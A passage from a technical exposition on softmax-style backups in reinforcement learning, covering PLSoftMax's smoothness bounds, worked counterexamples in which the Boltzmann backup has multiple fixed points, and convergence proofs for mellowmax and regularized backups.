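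A designer has to choose between a bound on ratios and a worst-case guarantee. The bound prevents any positive probability from becoming zero, but the guarantee requires an action's probability to become zero once its value is too far below the best action's.

### A piecewise-linear rule with a worst-case guarantee

In an ℓp norm, a drop from a small probability to zero is a small change. Epasto and colleagues use this to construct PLSoftMax (piecewise linear soft-max). The rule sorts the actions by value, counts how many lie within δ of the best, and applies a linear formula that depends on that count.

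The matrix formula is equivalent to a simpler procedure, which draws a cutoff uniformly at random between the highest value minus δ and the highest value, then chooses uniformly among the actions whose values reach the cutoff. An action whose value is more than δ below the highest is never chosen. At the values (1.0, 1.1) with δ = 0.2, the first action reaches the cutoff half the time and is chosen in half of those cases, so its probability is 0.25.

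From the ℓp norm of the value error to the ℓq norm of the change in probabilities, PLSoftMax has a constant of at most

(2/δ) · min{p + 1, q/(q − 1), log n}.

The logarithm must be to base 2 because, with two actions, the constant from the sup norm to the ℓ1 norm is 2/δ, and a natural logarithm would give only 1.39/δ.

If the Euclidean norm measures both changes, PLSoftMax's constant is at most 4/δ for any number of actions. Softmax with β = (log n)/δ has a Euclidean constant of up to (log n)/(2δ), which grows with n but exceeds 4/δ only when n is above about 3,000. For smaller sets of actions, the main advantage of PLSoftMax is its worst-case guarantee.

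The advantage in growth disappears when the value error is measured in the sup norm and the policy change in total variation. Only the log n term remains finite. Total variation is half the ℓ1 distance, so the constant is at most (log₂ n)/δ. Epasto and colleagues prove that any δ-approximate rule has a constant of at least (log₂ n)/(8δ), even if δ limits only the rule's expected loss. For two actions, this is the bound of 1/(8δ) derived above.

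The proof starts with two actions and repeatedly squares the number of actions. Each step combines two problems with n actions each into one with n² actions. Each new action is a pair, one from each problem, whose value is the sum of the two actions' values, and the losses add in the same way. A game-theoretic argument then shows that, at the original level of smoothness, some action values make the total loss at least 2δ. Squaring n therefore doubles the smoothness constant needed to keep the loss at δ. The proof covers n = 2, 4, 16, 256 and so on, which is enough to establish logarithmic growth.

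Epasto and colleagues also compare PLSoftMax with sparsemax, an earlier rule that gives some actions zero probability. With n actions, a value error of size ε in the sup norm can change sparsemax's probabilities by nε/2 in the ℓ1 norm, or 50ε for 100 actions. Like sparsemax, PLSoftMax with δ = 1 gives zero probability to every action valued more than 1 below the best, but the same error changes its probabilities by at most 13.3ε for 100 actions.

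### What zero probabilities cost

PLSoftMax does not bound probability ratios, and its KL divergence can be infinite. An agent that chooses only through this rule also never tries an action whose estimated value is more than δ below the highest estimate. If that estimate is too low, the agent gets no new experience of the action to correct it.

The worst-case guarantee applies to the values the rule receives. If these are estimates with value error ε, the true value of the chosen action may be up to δ + 2ε below that of the best action.

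The next table compares three rules for two actions, each tuned so that its expected loss is at most δ. Because this limits only the expected loss, PLSoftMax can use a window of 8δ for its cutoff, which makes it the same as the cut-off linear rule above.

| Rule | Largest change in total variation, per unit of value error | Largest change in log probability, per unit of value error |
|---|---|---|
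| PLSoftMax with window 8δ | 0.125/δ | Unlimited |
| Softmax | 0.139/δ | 0.557/δ |
| Permute-and-flip | 0.184/δ | 0.368/δ |

Permute-and-flip does better than softmax when changes in the policy are measured by probability ratios. It does worse when they are measured by total variation, because its probabilities change faster near a tie. Which rule is smoothest therefore depends on which kind of change matters to the designer.

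### Losses relative to the best value

A fixed tolerance δ, like β, is meaningful only if the scale of the values is known. When action values are positive, we can instead require the expected value to be at least (1 − δ) times the best value. The power mechanism of Epasto and colleagues does this by making each action's probability proportional to a power of its value, so multiplying all the values by 100 does not change the probabilities.

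Epasto and colleagues prove that no rule with a relative guarantee has a finite Lipschitz constant in any pair of ℓp norms. Suppose δ is below 1/2 and one of two actions has value g while the other has a value close to zero. The rule must give the first action a probability of about 1 − δ or more, however small g is. Swapping the two values therefore moves the policy by at least about 1 − 2δ, even when the change in values is arbitrarily small. The power mechanism is smooth only with respect to changes in the logarithms of the values.

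### Smoothing the maximum itself

A related limit applies to the log-sum-exp backup, which replaces the maximum with a smooth function. The two problems are connected because the derivatives of log-sum-exp with respect to the action values are the softmax policy's action probabilities.

Samakhoana and Grimmer (2025), in *An Elementary Proof of the Near Optimality of LogSumExp Smoothing*, consider all convex functions whose gradient changes by no more in the ℓ1 norm than the action values do in the sup norm. Log-sum-exp with β = 1 is one such function, and it exceeds the maximum by up to log n. Samakhoana and Grimmer prove that for large n, any such function that never falls below the maximum must exceed it somewhere by at least about 0.81 log n. Other such functions can therefore reduce the worst error by at most about a fifth. For a general β, both errors are divided by β.

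The proof tracks the gradient as more actions tie for best. When j actions tie far above the rest, the gradient component for each is close to 1/j. Increasing the number of tied actions from j to i changes the gradient by 2(1 − j/i) in the ℓ1 norm. Convexity and smoothness imply that the function's excess over the maximum then grows by at least half the square of this change, or 2(1 − j/i)².

For ten actions, the best sequence of steps goes from one tied action to three and then to ten. The two steps contribute 0.89 and 0.98, so the excess is at least 1.87. Log-sum-exp has an excess of log 10, or 2.30.

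Samakhoana and Grimmer also show that log-sum-exp is not exactly optimal for any n. They find the optimum for two and three actions. With two, the smallest possible excess is 0.5, against 0.69 for log-sum-exp, and the gradient of their optimal function is again a cut-off linear rule. The optimum for four or more actions is still unknown. Their lower bound is much stronger than the one they extract from the theorem of Epasto and colleagues. That weaker bound differs from log-sum-exp by a factor of four. They also pointed out a gap in the theorem's proof, which Epasto and colleagues have since fixed.

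The logarithm in these results comes from the sup norm, which allows errors in every action at once. If the Euclidean norm measures both changes, there is a smoothing that stays within 1/4 of the maximum for any number of actions.

### Ten actions and a tolerated loss of 0.1

For ten actions and δ = 0.1, the general formula gives β = (log 10)/0.1, or about 23. A value error of 0.01 can then move the action probabilities by up to tanh(0.115), or about 0.11, in total variation.

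This β is larger than necessary. With ten actions, softmax's loss is largest when nine of them tie at 2.10/β below the best, and it is then 1.10/β. A β of about 11 therefore keeps the loss within 0.1, and the same value error changes the probabilities by at most 0.055.

Softmax's constant at β = 11 is 5.5. The theorem for four actions requires a constant of at least 2.5, and adding six actions cannot lower that minimum, so no rule with the same tolerance could have a constant much below half of softmax's. A rule that must never pick an action more than 0.1 below the best needs a constant of at least 10, because its choice between two actions has to reverse completely when each value changes by slightly more than 0.1.

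## A counterexample in which the Boltzmann backup enlarges errors

The Boltzmann backup, B = Σ πᵢxᵢ, is an average of the action values, weighted by probabilities that depend on those same values. If the best action's value rises, the backup rises directly, and it rises further because that action now has more weight. The backup can therefore change by more than any of the action values did.

### The derivative of the backup

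The product rule gives

∂B/∂xᵢ = πᵢ + Σ xⱼ · ∂πⱼ/∂xᵢ.

The derivatives of the softmax policy turn the second term into βπᵢ(xᵢ − B), so

∂B/∂xᵢ = πᵢ(1 + β(xᵢ − B)).

This is the backup's sensitivity to action i. The sensitivities sum to 1, because the differences xᵢ − B average to zero under the policy. Raising every value by 0.1 therefore raises the backup by exactly 0.1, as it would for an ordinary average.

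A sensitivity can be negative, unlike the weights of an ordinary average. It is negative when the action's value is more than 1/β below the backup. Lowering that value then raises the backup, because the action loses probability to better actions.

With β = 1, the Boltzmann backup of the values (2.4, 0) is 2.2004. Lowering the second value to −0.1 raises the backup to 2.2104, and also raising the first value to 2.5 brings it to 2.3202. Each value has changed by 0.1, but the backup has changed by 0.1199, so the Boltzmann backup is not a non-expansion.

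The backup cannot enlarge the difference between two lists of values if no sensitivity is negative anywhere between them. No sensitivity is negative there when the values in each list lie within 1/β of one another. With two actions, the lower one's sensitivity becomes negative when the gap exceeds 1.278/β. When the gap is very large, that action has almost no probability and its sensitivity is close to zero, so the enlargement is confined to gaps of a few multiples of 1/β. In the running example, where the gap is 0.1, the enlargement is greatest at β ≈ 24.

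### The exact Lipschitz constant

As with the rows of the policy's Jacobian, the Lipschitz constant in the sup norm is the largest possible sum of the absolute sensitivities.

For two actions, let D be β times the gap and p the better action's probability. The better action's sensitivity is p(1 + (1 − p)D), and the other's is 1 minus this. When the second is negative, the absolute values add up to

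2p − 1 + 2p(1 − p)D.

Since p changes with D at the rate p(1 − p), the sum is largest where D(2p − 1) = 2, and its value there is D/2. The solution is D = 2.3994, so the constant is 1.1997. The constant is the same for every β, which only determines the size of the gap at which the worst case occurs.

For n actions, the identities log πᵢ = βxᵢ − log Z and βB = log Z − H give

β(xᵢ − B) = log πᵢ + H,

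where H is the policy's entropy. The sensitivity of action i is therefore πᵢ(1 + H + log πᵢ), which depends only on the probabilities.

Let A be the set of actions with positive sensitivity and P its total probability. The sensitivities in A add up to P + P(1 − P)D, where D is now β times the difference between the policy's average value inside A and its average value outside. Taking the average of log πᵢ inside and outside A gives

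D = log(P/(1 − P)) + H_rest − H_A.

Here H_A is the entropy of the policy's choice once it has picked an action in A, and H_rest is the corresponding entropy outside A. For a given P, D is largest when A contains one action, which makes H_A zero, and the other n − 1 actions tie, which makes H_rest equal to log(n − 1). The worst case is thus a single good action above a crowd of equally poor ones. The calculation for two actions then carries over, and the constant is again D/2, where D solves

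D = log(n − 1) + log((D + 2)/(D − 2)).

| Number of actions | Lipschitz constant K | Discount factors with γK below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.20 | below about 0.83 |
| 3 | 1.33 | below about 0.75 |
| 10 | 1.75 | below about 0.57 |
| 100 | 2.69 | below about 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 3.73 | below about 0.27 |

For large n, the constant K grows like half of log n. Value iteration with the Boltzmann backup is still a contraction when γK is below 1, which holds if the horizon is short enough. With two actions, this covers discount factors up to 0.83, or a horizon 1/(1 − γ) of about six steps. Designers often choose a γ of 0.9 or more, where this argument does not guarantee a contraction.

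### A one-state example with three fixed points

An agent is in a state with two actions. Leaving gives a reward of 0 and ends the process. Staying gives a reward of 0.2 and returns the agent to the same state. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, always staying earns the highest possible discounted return, 0.2/(1 − 0.99) = 20.

Value iteration only has to track one number here, the state's backed-up value V. Leaving is worth 0 and staying is worth q = 0.2 + 0.99V, so each round of Boltzmann backups replaces V with

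q/(1 + exp(−βq)).

At β = 1, this update has three fixed points. The last column of the table gives the factor by which one round multiplies a small deviation from each one.

| Fixed point V | Probability of staying | Factor per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.334 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 2.47 | 0.93 | 1.09 |
| 20.0 | above 0.99999999 | 0.99 |

Deviations shrink near the fixed points 0.334 and 20, so both are stable. Near the fixed point 2.47, they grow by about 9% per round, so the iteration reaches it only if it starts there exactly. Starting from V = 2.4, the value falls to 2.394 in the first round and eventually to 0.334. Starting from V = 2.5, it rises to 2.503 in the first round and eventually to 20, so an initial difference of 0.1 grows to 19.7. With the maximum as the backup, every starting value leads to 20.

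The low fixed point correctly gives the value of its own policy, since an agent that stays with probability 0.63 at every step collects 0.334 on average. Staying is worth little to this agent because it will probably leave soon, and that low value in turn makes it likely to leave soon. At the high fixed point, the high value of staying makes the agent likely to stay, which keeps the value high.

The number of fixed points depends on β. Writing u = βq and rearranging the fixed-point equation gives

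β = 5u(1 − 0.99/(1 + exp(−u))).

As u increases from zero, the right-hand side rises to 1.44 at u ≈ 1.33, falls to 0.37 at u ≈ 6.25, and then rises without limit. The equation therefore has three solutions when β is between about 0.37 and 1.44, and one outside that range.

| β | Low fixed point | Unstable fixed point | High fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.22 | none | none |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 8.48 | 19.9 |
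| 1 | 0.33 | 2.47 | 20.0 |
| 1.4 | 0.56 | 0.98 | 20.0 |
| 2 | none | none | 20.0 |

The unstable fixed point separates the starting values that lead down from those that lead up. At β = 0.5, the iteration reaches the good solution only if it starts above 8.48, whereas at β = 1.4 starting at 1 is enough.

The outcome can also depend on earlier values of β. If β rises slowly from 0.3 while the iteration runs, V follows the low fixed point, reaching about 0.73 before it jumps to 20 when β passes 1.44. If β then decreases, V stays high until β drops below 0.37, at which point V falls from about 16.8 to 0.23.

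This example requires a long horizon because only the value of staying varies, and the backup's sensitivity to the value of one of two actions never exceeds 1.0998. When γ is below 0.909, each round therefore multiplies an error by a factor below 1, and no choice of β or reward produces a second fixed point.

### Asadi and Littman's two-state process

Littman's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Sequential Decision Making* (1996), showed by counterexample that the Boltzmann backup is not a non-expansion. That leaves open whether value iteration can go wrong. In *A New Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Asadi and Littman presented what they believed to be the first published decision process with two fixed points under this backup.

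Their process has two states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.98. The second state ends the process, so the algorithm only has to learn the values of the two actions in the first. They found two fixed points for β between 16.53 and 16.78, and one for other values of β. They also mapped the direction of the updates at β = 16.53. From some starting estimates, an update moves the values away from both fixed points, and progress between the two points is extremely slow.

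A third fixed point probably lies in that slow region. Because the agent makes a choice in only one state, the iteration again reduces to a single number. If two fixed points of a continuous update are both stable, the update lowers values just above the lower one and raises values just below the higher one, so it must leave some value between them unchanged. A search that relies on repeated updates would miss this point because the updates would move away from it.

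Asadi and Littman also ran SARSA, an algorithm that learns from experience instead of from known transition probabilities. After each step, SARSA moves the estimate for the action just taken part of the way towards a target, which is the reward received plus γ times the estimated value of the next action the agent selects. If the agent selects that action with a softmax policy, the average target contains the Boltzmann backup, so SARSA is a noisy version of value iteration with that backup.

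With β = 16.53 and each update moving an estimate 0.1 of the way to its target, the value estimates never settled. Asadi and Littman attribute this to random updates that carry the estimates back and forth between the two fixed points. The plot shows one run, and a constant step size would cause some fluctuation even around a single fixed point. The step size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because the estimates converged quickly in a repeat of the experiment that used a policy based on mellowmax, a backup that is a non-expansion.

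Random exploration is not the cause either. SARSA converges in small problems like this one when the agent acts greedily except for a fixed fraction of random moves. The backup for that policy, a fixed mixture of the maximum and the mean, is a non-expansion.

The range of β that gives two fixed points is only 0.25 wide in this process, so a designer who didn't know about it would probably pick a value outside it. The range in the one-state example is much wider, from 0.37 to 1.44. Multiple fixed points seem to be uncommon in processes not designed to have them. Asadi and Littman found them in 3 of 200 randomly generated processes.

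### How far the values can end up from the optimum

Even when the iteration doesn't converge, its values stay bounded. The Boltzmann backup is a weighted average of the action values with positive weights, so it always lies between the lowest and highest of them. Song, Parr and Carin (2019), in *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator*, show that if the starting values lie between the smallest and largest immediate rewards, every later value lies between those two rewards, each divided by 1 − γ. They wanted to know how much damage the backup could do because game-playing networks trained with it had scored well despite the negative result.

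The iterated Boltzmann values also end up at or below the optimal ones, whether or not they converge, as Song and colleagues prove. A weighted average never exceeds the maximum, so Boltzmann backups never produce higher values than ordinary value iteration when both start from the same table.

Pan and colleagues bound the size of the error for a fixed β. Each backup falls short of the maximum by at most (log n)/β. In each round, the discount shrinks the existing distance to the optimal state values by a factor of γ, and the new shortfall adds at most (log n)/β. In the long run, the total is therefore at most

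(log n)/(β(1 − γ)).

In the one-state example at β = 1, this bound is 69, which is uninformative because all the values lie between 0 and 20. With two actions, the shortfall never exceeds 0.278/β, and the same argument then gives a bound of 27.8. The actual error at the low fixed point is 19.7, which is the shortfall there of 0.197 per round multiplied by 1/(1 − γ) = 100 through discounting.

The bound of 27.8 cannot be improved. If the reward for staying is 0.2885 instead of 0.2, V = 1 is a stable fixed point at β = 1, while the optimal value is 28.85, so the error reaches the full 27.8. With two actions and γ = 0.99, guaranteeing an error of at most 1 for every process therefore requires a β of at least 27.8.

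Pan and colleagues add a second limit of 2R/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest absolute reward, and take the smaller of the two. The second limit never helps, because in the long run all the values lie between −R/(1 − γ) and R/(1 − γ), so no error can exceed 2R/(1 − γ), which is smaller.

Song and colleagues derived a different bound by considering each inferior action separately. With n actions, the error in the action values is at most

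(γ(n − 1)/(1 − γ)) · max{1/(β + 2), 2Q_max/(1 + exp(β))},

where Q_max is the largest reward divided by 1 − γ. For the one-state example at β = 10, this gives 8.25, compared with 6.93 from Pan and colleagues' bound. The actual error there is negligible, since the low fixed point has disappeared. The difference between the bounds grows with the number of actions, because one contains n − 1 and the other log n. According to a condition that Pan and colleagues derive, theirs is the smaller for ten actions and γ = 0.99 whenever β is at least about 0.7.

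Song and colleagues also state a positive lower bound on the shortfall for every table of values that arises during the iteration. This cannot be right in general, because the shortfall is zero when all the action values in a state are equal.

### How fast the error falls as β grows

The bounds above fall roughly in proportion to 1/β, but Song and colleagues claim that the error falls exponentially in β. In their proof, an action whose value is d below the best contributes at most d · exp(−βd) to the shortfall. They use the smallest positive gap in the state in the exponent for every inferior action.

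That gap depends on the current table of values, which changes from round to round and depends on β. The proof doesn't give the gap a positive lower bound. If the gap d shrinks in proportion to 1/β, then βd stays constant and the exponential factor doesn't shrink.

In the one-state example, the error can shrink as slowly as 1/β when the process is allowed to vary with β. If the reward for staying is 0.2885/β, the whole problem scales with 1/β, with a stable fixed point at V = 1/β and an optimal value of 28.85/β. The error is then 27.8/β for every β, so no single exponential bound can hold for all processes.

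For a single process with finitely many states and actions, the error does eventually fall exponentially. Let g be the smallest positive amount by which any action's optimal value falls below the best in its state. By Pan and colleagues' bound, the iterated values end up within g/2 of the optimal ones once β is at least

2(log n)/(g(1 − γ)).

An inferior action has an optimal value G below the best, where G is at least g. Its iterated value ends up no higher than its optimal value, and the best action's iterated value ends up at most g/2 below its optimal value. The gap between the two iterated values is therefore at least G/2, so the policy gives the inferior action a probability of at most exp(−βG/2). Choosing the inferior action reduces the value by G, while choosing among actions that tie for best doesn't reduce it. If S is the largest sum of G · exp(−βG/2) over the inferior actions in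 any one state, the long-run error is at most S/(1 − γ).

The exponential rate thus depends on gaps between the optimal action values, which are fixed for a given process, and it may not apply until β is large. In the one-state example, g is 20 and the argument holds only when β is at least 6.9, where it limits the error to less than 10⁻²⁶. With a gap of 0.1 and the same discount factor, β would have to be at least about 1,390.

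Some problems have no smallest positive gap. Whitehouse, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference on Optimal Policy Values and Other Irregular Functionals via Softmax Smoothing*, estimate how well people would do if each received their best treatment. The maximum over treatments has no derivative where two treatments tie, which invalidates the standard confidence intervals. They replace the maximum with the Boltzmann average and increase β as the sample grows.

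The gap between treatments varies from person to person, and in a large population it can be arbitrarily small. The general bound on the average shortfall is proportional to 1/β. Whitehouse and colleagues show that if the probability density of the positive gaps is bounded near zero, the shortfall falls as 1/β², which is faster than the general bound but much slower than exponential decay. For two treatments and a density of c near zero, integrating the shortfall over the gaps gives about 0.82c/β².

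A person for whom all n treatments are equally good adds nothing to this error. With the log-sum-exp backup, each such person would add exactly (log n)/β.

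## Convergence proofs for mellowmax and other replacement backups

The Boltzmann backup enlarges errors when some of its sensitivities are negative, because the positive ones then add up to more than 1. A backup whose sensitivities are never negative and always sum to 1 cannot do this. Asadi and Littman (2017), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed such a backup and called it mellowmax:

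M = (1/ω) log((1/n) Σ exp(ωxᵢ)).

Mellowmax averages the exponentials of the n action values and then takes a logarithm to return to the original scale. Its parameter ω corresponds to β. Mellowmax equals the log-sum-exp backup at β = ω minus the constant (log n)/ω.

### Why mellowmax cannot enlarge an error

The derivative of mellowmax with respect to one action value is

∂M/∂xᵢ = exp(ωxᵢ)/Σ exp(ωxⱼ),

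which is the probability of action i under a softmax policy with β = ω. A small error e therefore changes M by Σ πᵢeᵢ. This is an average of the errors, so it cannot exceed the largest of them, and following the line from x to x + e extends the result to errors of any size. The Boltzmann backup uses the softmax probabilities to weight the values themselves. In mellowmax they weight only the changes in the values.

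Asadi and Littman's own proof uses no calculus. If no action value rises by more than d, each exponential grows by a factor of at most exp(ωd), and so does their average. Mellowmax is the logarithm of that average divided by ω, so it rises by at most d. The same argument shows that if no action value falls by more than d, mellowmax falls by at most d.

The previous section moved the values from (2.4, 0) to (2.5, −0.1), which changed the Boltzmann backup at β = 1 by 0.1199. The same move changes mellowmax at ω = 1 by 0.085, from 1.794 to 1.878. Mellowmax is a non-expansion, so value iteration with it is a contraction with constant γ and has exactly one fixed point for any ω and γ.

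As ω approaches zero, exp(ωxᵢ) is close to 1 + ωxᵢ, and mellowmax approaches the mean of the action values. For large ω the best action dominates the sum. The average of the exponentials lies between exp(ω max xᵢ)/n and exp(ω max xᵢ), so

max xᵢ − (log n)/ω ≤ M ≤ max xᵢ.

Mellowmax thus approaches the maximum as ω grows, and negative values of ω move it towards the minimum. The gap to the maximum is zero when all the actions tie and approaches (log n)/ω when one action is far better than the rest. The Boltzmann backup's gap, by contrast, disappears once the best action is far enough ahead. When β = ω, mellowmax never exceeds the Boltzmann backup, because M = B − (log n − H)/ω and the entropy H is at most log n.

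### Backups that subtract a penalty on the policy

Mellowmax belongs to a large family of backups that all converge for the same reason. Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019), in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, define the family by

max over p of Σ pᵢxᵢ − Ω(p),

where p is a probability vector over the actions and Ω is a convex function that assigns a cost to each such vector. The backup is the best achievable expected value after this cost.

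Suppose two lists of action values, x and y, differ by at most d in any entry, and let p be the policy that attains the maximum for x. The backup of x is Σ pᵢxᵢ − Ω(p). The backup of y is at least Σ pᵢyᵢ − Ω(p), because p is one of the policies in the maximisation. Subtracting cancels the penalty, so the backup of x exceeds that of y by at most Σ pᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ), which is at most d. The same argument with x and y swapped shows that the two backups differ by at most d, so the backup is a non-expansion.

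The same inequality also gives the gradient of the backup. If the policy p attains the maximum at x, then Σ pᵢyᵢ − Ω(p) is a linear function of y that equals the backup at y = x and never exceeds it. So if the backup has a gradient at x, that gradient is p.

The following table shows members of the family and their values at β = ω = 10 for the running example, where the true action values are (1.0, 1.1).

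| Backup | Penalty Ω(p) | Maximising policy | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0 | Greedy | 1.100 |
| Log-sum-exp | −H/β | Softmax | 1.131 |
| Mellowmax | (log n − H)/ω | Softmax with β = ω | 1.062 |
| Sparse (Tsallis) | −(1 − Σ pᵢ²)/(2β) | Sparsemax | 1.100 |

Mellowmax's penalty is the KL divergence from the policy to the uniform distribution, divided by ω. The sparse backup replaces the usual entropy with Tsallis entropy, (1 − Σ pᵢ²)/2, a different measure of how spread out the probabilities are. The maximising policy for this backup is sparsemax. In the running example, a gap of 0.1 is just large enough at β = 10 to give the worse action zero probability, so the backup equals the maximum. The backup never exceeds the maximum by as much as 1/(2β), however many actions there are. At β = 1, subtracting 1/4 from it gives a smoothing within 1/4 of the maximum, as mentioned in an earlier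 section for the Euclidean norm.

*A Regularized Approach to Sparse Optimal Policy in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves the same contraction for penalties that sum a function of each action's probability. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025) uses the construction for agents that observe only part of the state.

The proof of non-expansion, and therefore of convergence, relies on the form of the backup and doesn't use the convexity of the penalty Ω. Geist and colleagues assume strong convexity, meaning that Ω curves upwards at least as fast as some quadratic, because it makes the maximising policy unique and Lipschitz in the action values. The maximum has no penalty, and its values still converge, but its policy jumps at a tie.

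The Boltzmann backup does not fit this form. The softmax policy maximises expected value plus H/β, but the backup returns only the expected value. No other penalty would make it fit, because every backup of this form is a non-expansion and the Boltzmann backup is not.

Geist and colleagues also bound the distance from the fixed point to the optimal state values. If the penalty always lies between a and b, each state's value at the fixed point is at most b/(1−γ) below its optimal value and at most −a/(1−γ) above it. Mellowmax's penalty runs from 0 to (log n)/ω, so its values are never too high and are too low by at most

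(log n)/(ω(1−γ)).

The same limit applies to how far log-sum-exp values can be too high, and they are never too low. With two actions and γ = 0.99, mellowmax needs an ω of about 69 to guarantee an error of at most 1, while the Boltzmann backup needs a β of only 27.8.

Geist and colleagues show that when each iteration adds new error, the accumulated effect of these errors has the same bound as in algorithms without a penalty. They note that this justifies using penalties but does not explain why algorithms that use them perform well in practice.

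### Log-sum-exp compared with mellowmax

Using mellowmax instead of log-sum-exp has the same effect as subtracting (log n)/ω from the reward for every decision among n actions. If every state has n actions and the process never ends, this subtraction happens at every step whatever the agent does, so all state values at the fixed point are lower by (log n)/(ω(1−γ)). A softmax policy doesn't change when all action values shift by the same amount, so the two backups lead to exactly the same policy.

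An agent that can end the process can also escape the charge. In the one-state example from the previous section, staying pays 0.2 per step and leaving ends the process, so the optimal value is 20. The two backups have these fixed points:

| Parameter (β or ω) | Log-sum-exp | Mellowmax |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 0.246 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 13.1 |

At ω = 1 the penalty is log 2, or about 0.69, for each decision, which is more than the 0.2 an agent would earn by always staying. The softmax policy for the mellowmax values stays with probability 0.61 and collects 0.307 on average. Because the fixed point is unique, the iteration converges to these inaccurate values even if it starts from the correct value of 20. The Boltzmann backup at β = 1 would have remained at 20 from the same start.

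At ω = 10 the amount subtracted per step falls to 0.069, which leaves 0.131 per step and a total of 13.07. This is 6.93 too low, the largest error that the bound allows. But a softmax policy with β = 10 that uses these values still almost certainly stays and collects 20, so the policy is right in this case despite the error in the values.

Log-sum-exp does well in this example because the best policy is nearly deterministic and so receives almost no entropy bonus. It does badly if the reward for staying is −0.2 instead of 0.2. The agent should then leave at once, for a value of 0. At β = 1, log-sum-exp values the state at 1.64, because an agent that stays can keep collecting the bonus for random choices. Its softmax policy stays with probability 0.81 and loses 0.80 on average, whereas the mellowmax policy stays with probability 0.41 and loses 0.14.

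A similar bias arises when the number of actions varies between states. *Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that, with k actions, log-sum-exp can exceed the maximum by up to (log k)/ω and mellowmax can fall short of it by up to the same amount. For example, at ω = 10, log-sum-exp gives 1.46 for a state with 100 actions all worth 1, but 1 for a state with a single action worth 1. Mellowmax gives 1 for both. If only one of the 100 actions is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, log-sum-exp is almost exact, but mellowmax gives 0.54.

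"Soft Q-learning" usually means Q-learning with the log-sum-exp backup, but *Finite-Time Error Analysis of Soft Q-Learning* (2024) also uses the name for a version with the Boltzmann backup. Readers therefore need to check which backup a paper means.

### A policy whose expected value is mellowmax

With a softmax policy, SARSA's average target contains the Boltzmann backup, so the guarantee for mellowmax does not apply. Asadi and Littman therefore looked for a policy whose expected action value equals the mellowmax of the action values. Many policies can satisfy this when there are more than two actions, so they chose the one with the highest entropy.

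The method of Lagrange multipliers shows that log pᵢ must be a linear function of xᵢ under this policy. It is therefore a softmax policy, with a β that depends on the state and solves

Σ exp(β(xᵢ − M))(xᵢ − M) = 0.

If all the values are equal, every β gives the same policy. Otherwise, the left side increases with β, from negative when β is very negative to positive when β is large, so there is exactly one root. Asadi and Littman found it numerically with Brent's method, a standard root-finding algorithm. The root lies between 0 and ω because the expected value at β = 0 is the mean, which is at most M, and the expected value at β = ω is the Boltzmann backup, which is at least M.

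With two actions and a gap g between their values, the better action's probability has an explicit formula:

p = log((1 + exp(ωg))/2)/(ωg).

The table compares this policy at ω = 10 with an ordinary softmax policy at β = 10.

| Gap g | β found by root-finding | Better action's probability, mellowmax policy | Better action's probability, softmax at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.90 | 0.620 | 0.731 |
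| 1 | 2.60 | 0.931 | 0.99995 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.993 | almost 1 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.9993 | almost 1 |

As the gap shrinks to zero, β tends to ω/2. The mellowmax policy is therefore half as sensitive to small errors near a tie as softmax with β = ω. In the running example, where the errors swap the values 1.0 and 1.1, the mellowmax policy changes by 0.24 in total variation, compared with 0.46 for softmax.

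As the gap g grows, β falls towards zero, but slowly enough that the better action's probability still approaches 1. When g is large, the worse action has a probability of about 0.69/(ωg), so the expected loss stays at about 0.69/ω however much the gap grows. Under an ordinary softmax policy, the worse action's probability shrinks exponentially with the gap, so the expected loss approaches zero.

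This loss accumulates in the one-state example. At ω = 10, the mellowmax policy leaves with probability 0.0053 at each step and collects 13.07. This equals the fixed point of the backup, because the backup is now the expected value of the agent's next choice. The learned values are therefore accurate for the mellowmax policy, but that policy does worse than the ordinary softmax policy at β = 10, which would collect 20 with the same action values.

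### Asadi and Littman's trials

Asadi and Littman first tested mellowmax on their two-state process, in which the Boltzmann backup had two fixed points. With ω = 16.55, updates from every part of their plot moved quickly towards a single point, and value iteration finished in far fewer rounds.

They then generated 200 random decision processes. To get the transition probabilities, they took small random entries, added noise with mean 1 to about half of them and noise with mean 100 to about a tenth, and normalised the result. They generated the rewards in a similar way and scaled them to a maximum of 0.5. They counted a run as a failure if it had not stopped after 1,000 iterations.

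| Backup | Failed to stop | More than one fixed point | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | 8 of 200 | 3 of 200 | 231.65 |
| Mellowmax | 0 | 0 | 201.32 |

Mellowmax's count of zero processes with multiple fixed points follows from the proof, so the Boltzmann failures are more informative. At least five of the eight failures occurred in processes where Asadi and Littman found only one fixed point, so the Boltzmann backup can fail without a second one. Some of these runs may have been converging too slowly to finish in 1,000 rounds. The comparison also doesn't measure accuracy, where mellowmax is weakest.

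The second trial used a taxi that moves through a grid and receives a reward of 1 for delivering one passenger, 3 for two and 15 for all three. Agents need to explore because they can easily learn to deliver only some of the passengers. Asadi and Littman trained SARSA agents for 300,000 steps, with 25 runs per setting and a learning rate tuned for each setting. Agents that acted greedily except for a fixed fraction of random moves rarely delivered everyone. Softmax and maximum-entropy mellowmax policies both earned much more reward, and mellowmax did no worse than softmax. The result suggests that mellowmax can be stable without hindering exploration, but it does not show that the Boltzmann backup does any harm.

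In the third trial, a small neural network learned to land a simulated spacecraft, with a reward of 100 for a safe landing and a penalty of 100 for a crash. Asadi and Littman used the mellowmax policy to turn the network's outputs into action probabilities. Averaged over 400 runs of 40,000 episodes each, mellowmax at its best setting outperformed ordinary softmax at its best setting. This is weak evidence about convergence, because the training method, REINFORCE, adjusts the policy from the total rewards of complete episodes and never backs up values from one state to another. The advantage must come from the shape of the policy, perhaps because it is more likely to keep trying actions that look much worse.

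### Soft mellowmax

Mellowmax gives every action the same weight in its average, so many poor actions can pull its value well below the maximum. Gan, Zhang and Tan (2020), in *Stabilizing Q Learning Via Soft Mellowmax Operator*, call this oversmoothing and expect it to be worst when rewards are sparse or there are many actions. They replace the equal weights with softmax weights that have their own parameter α:

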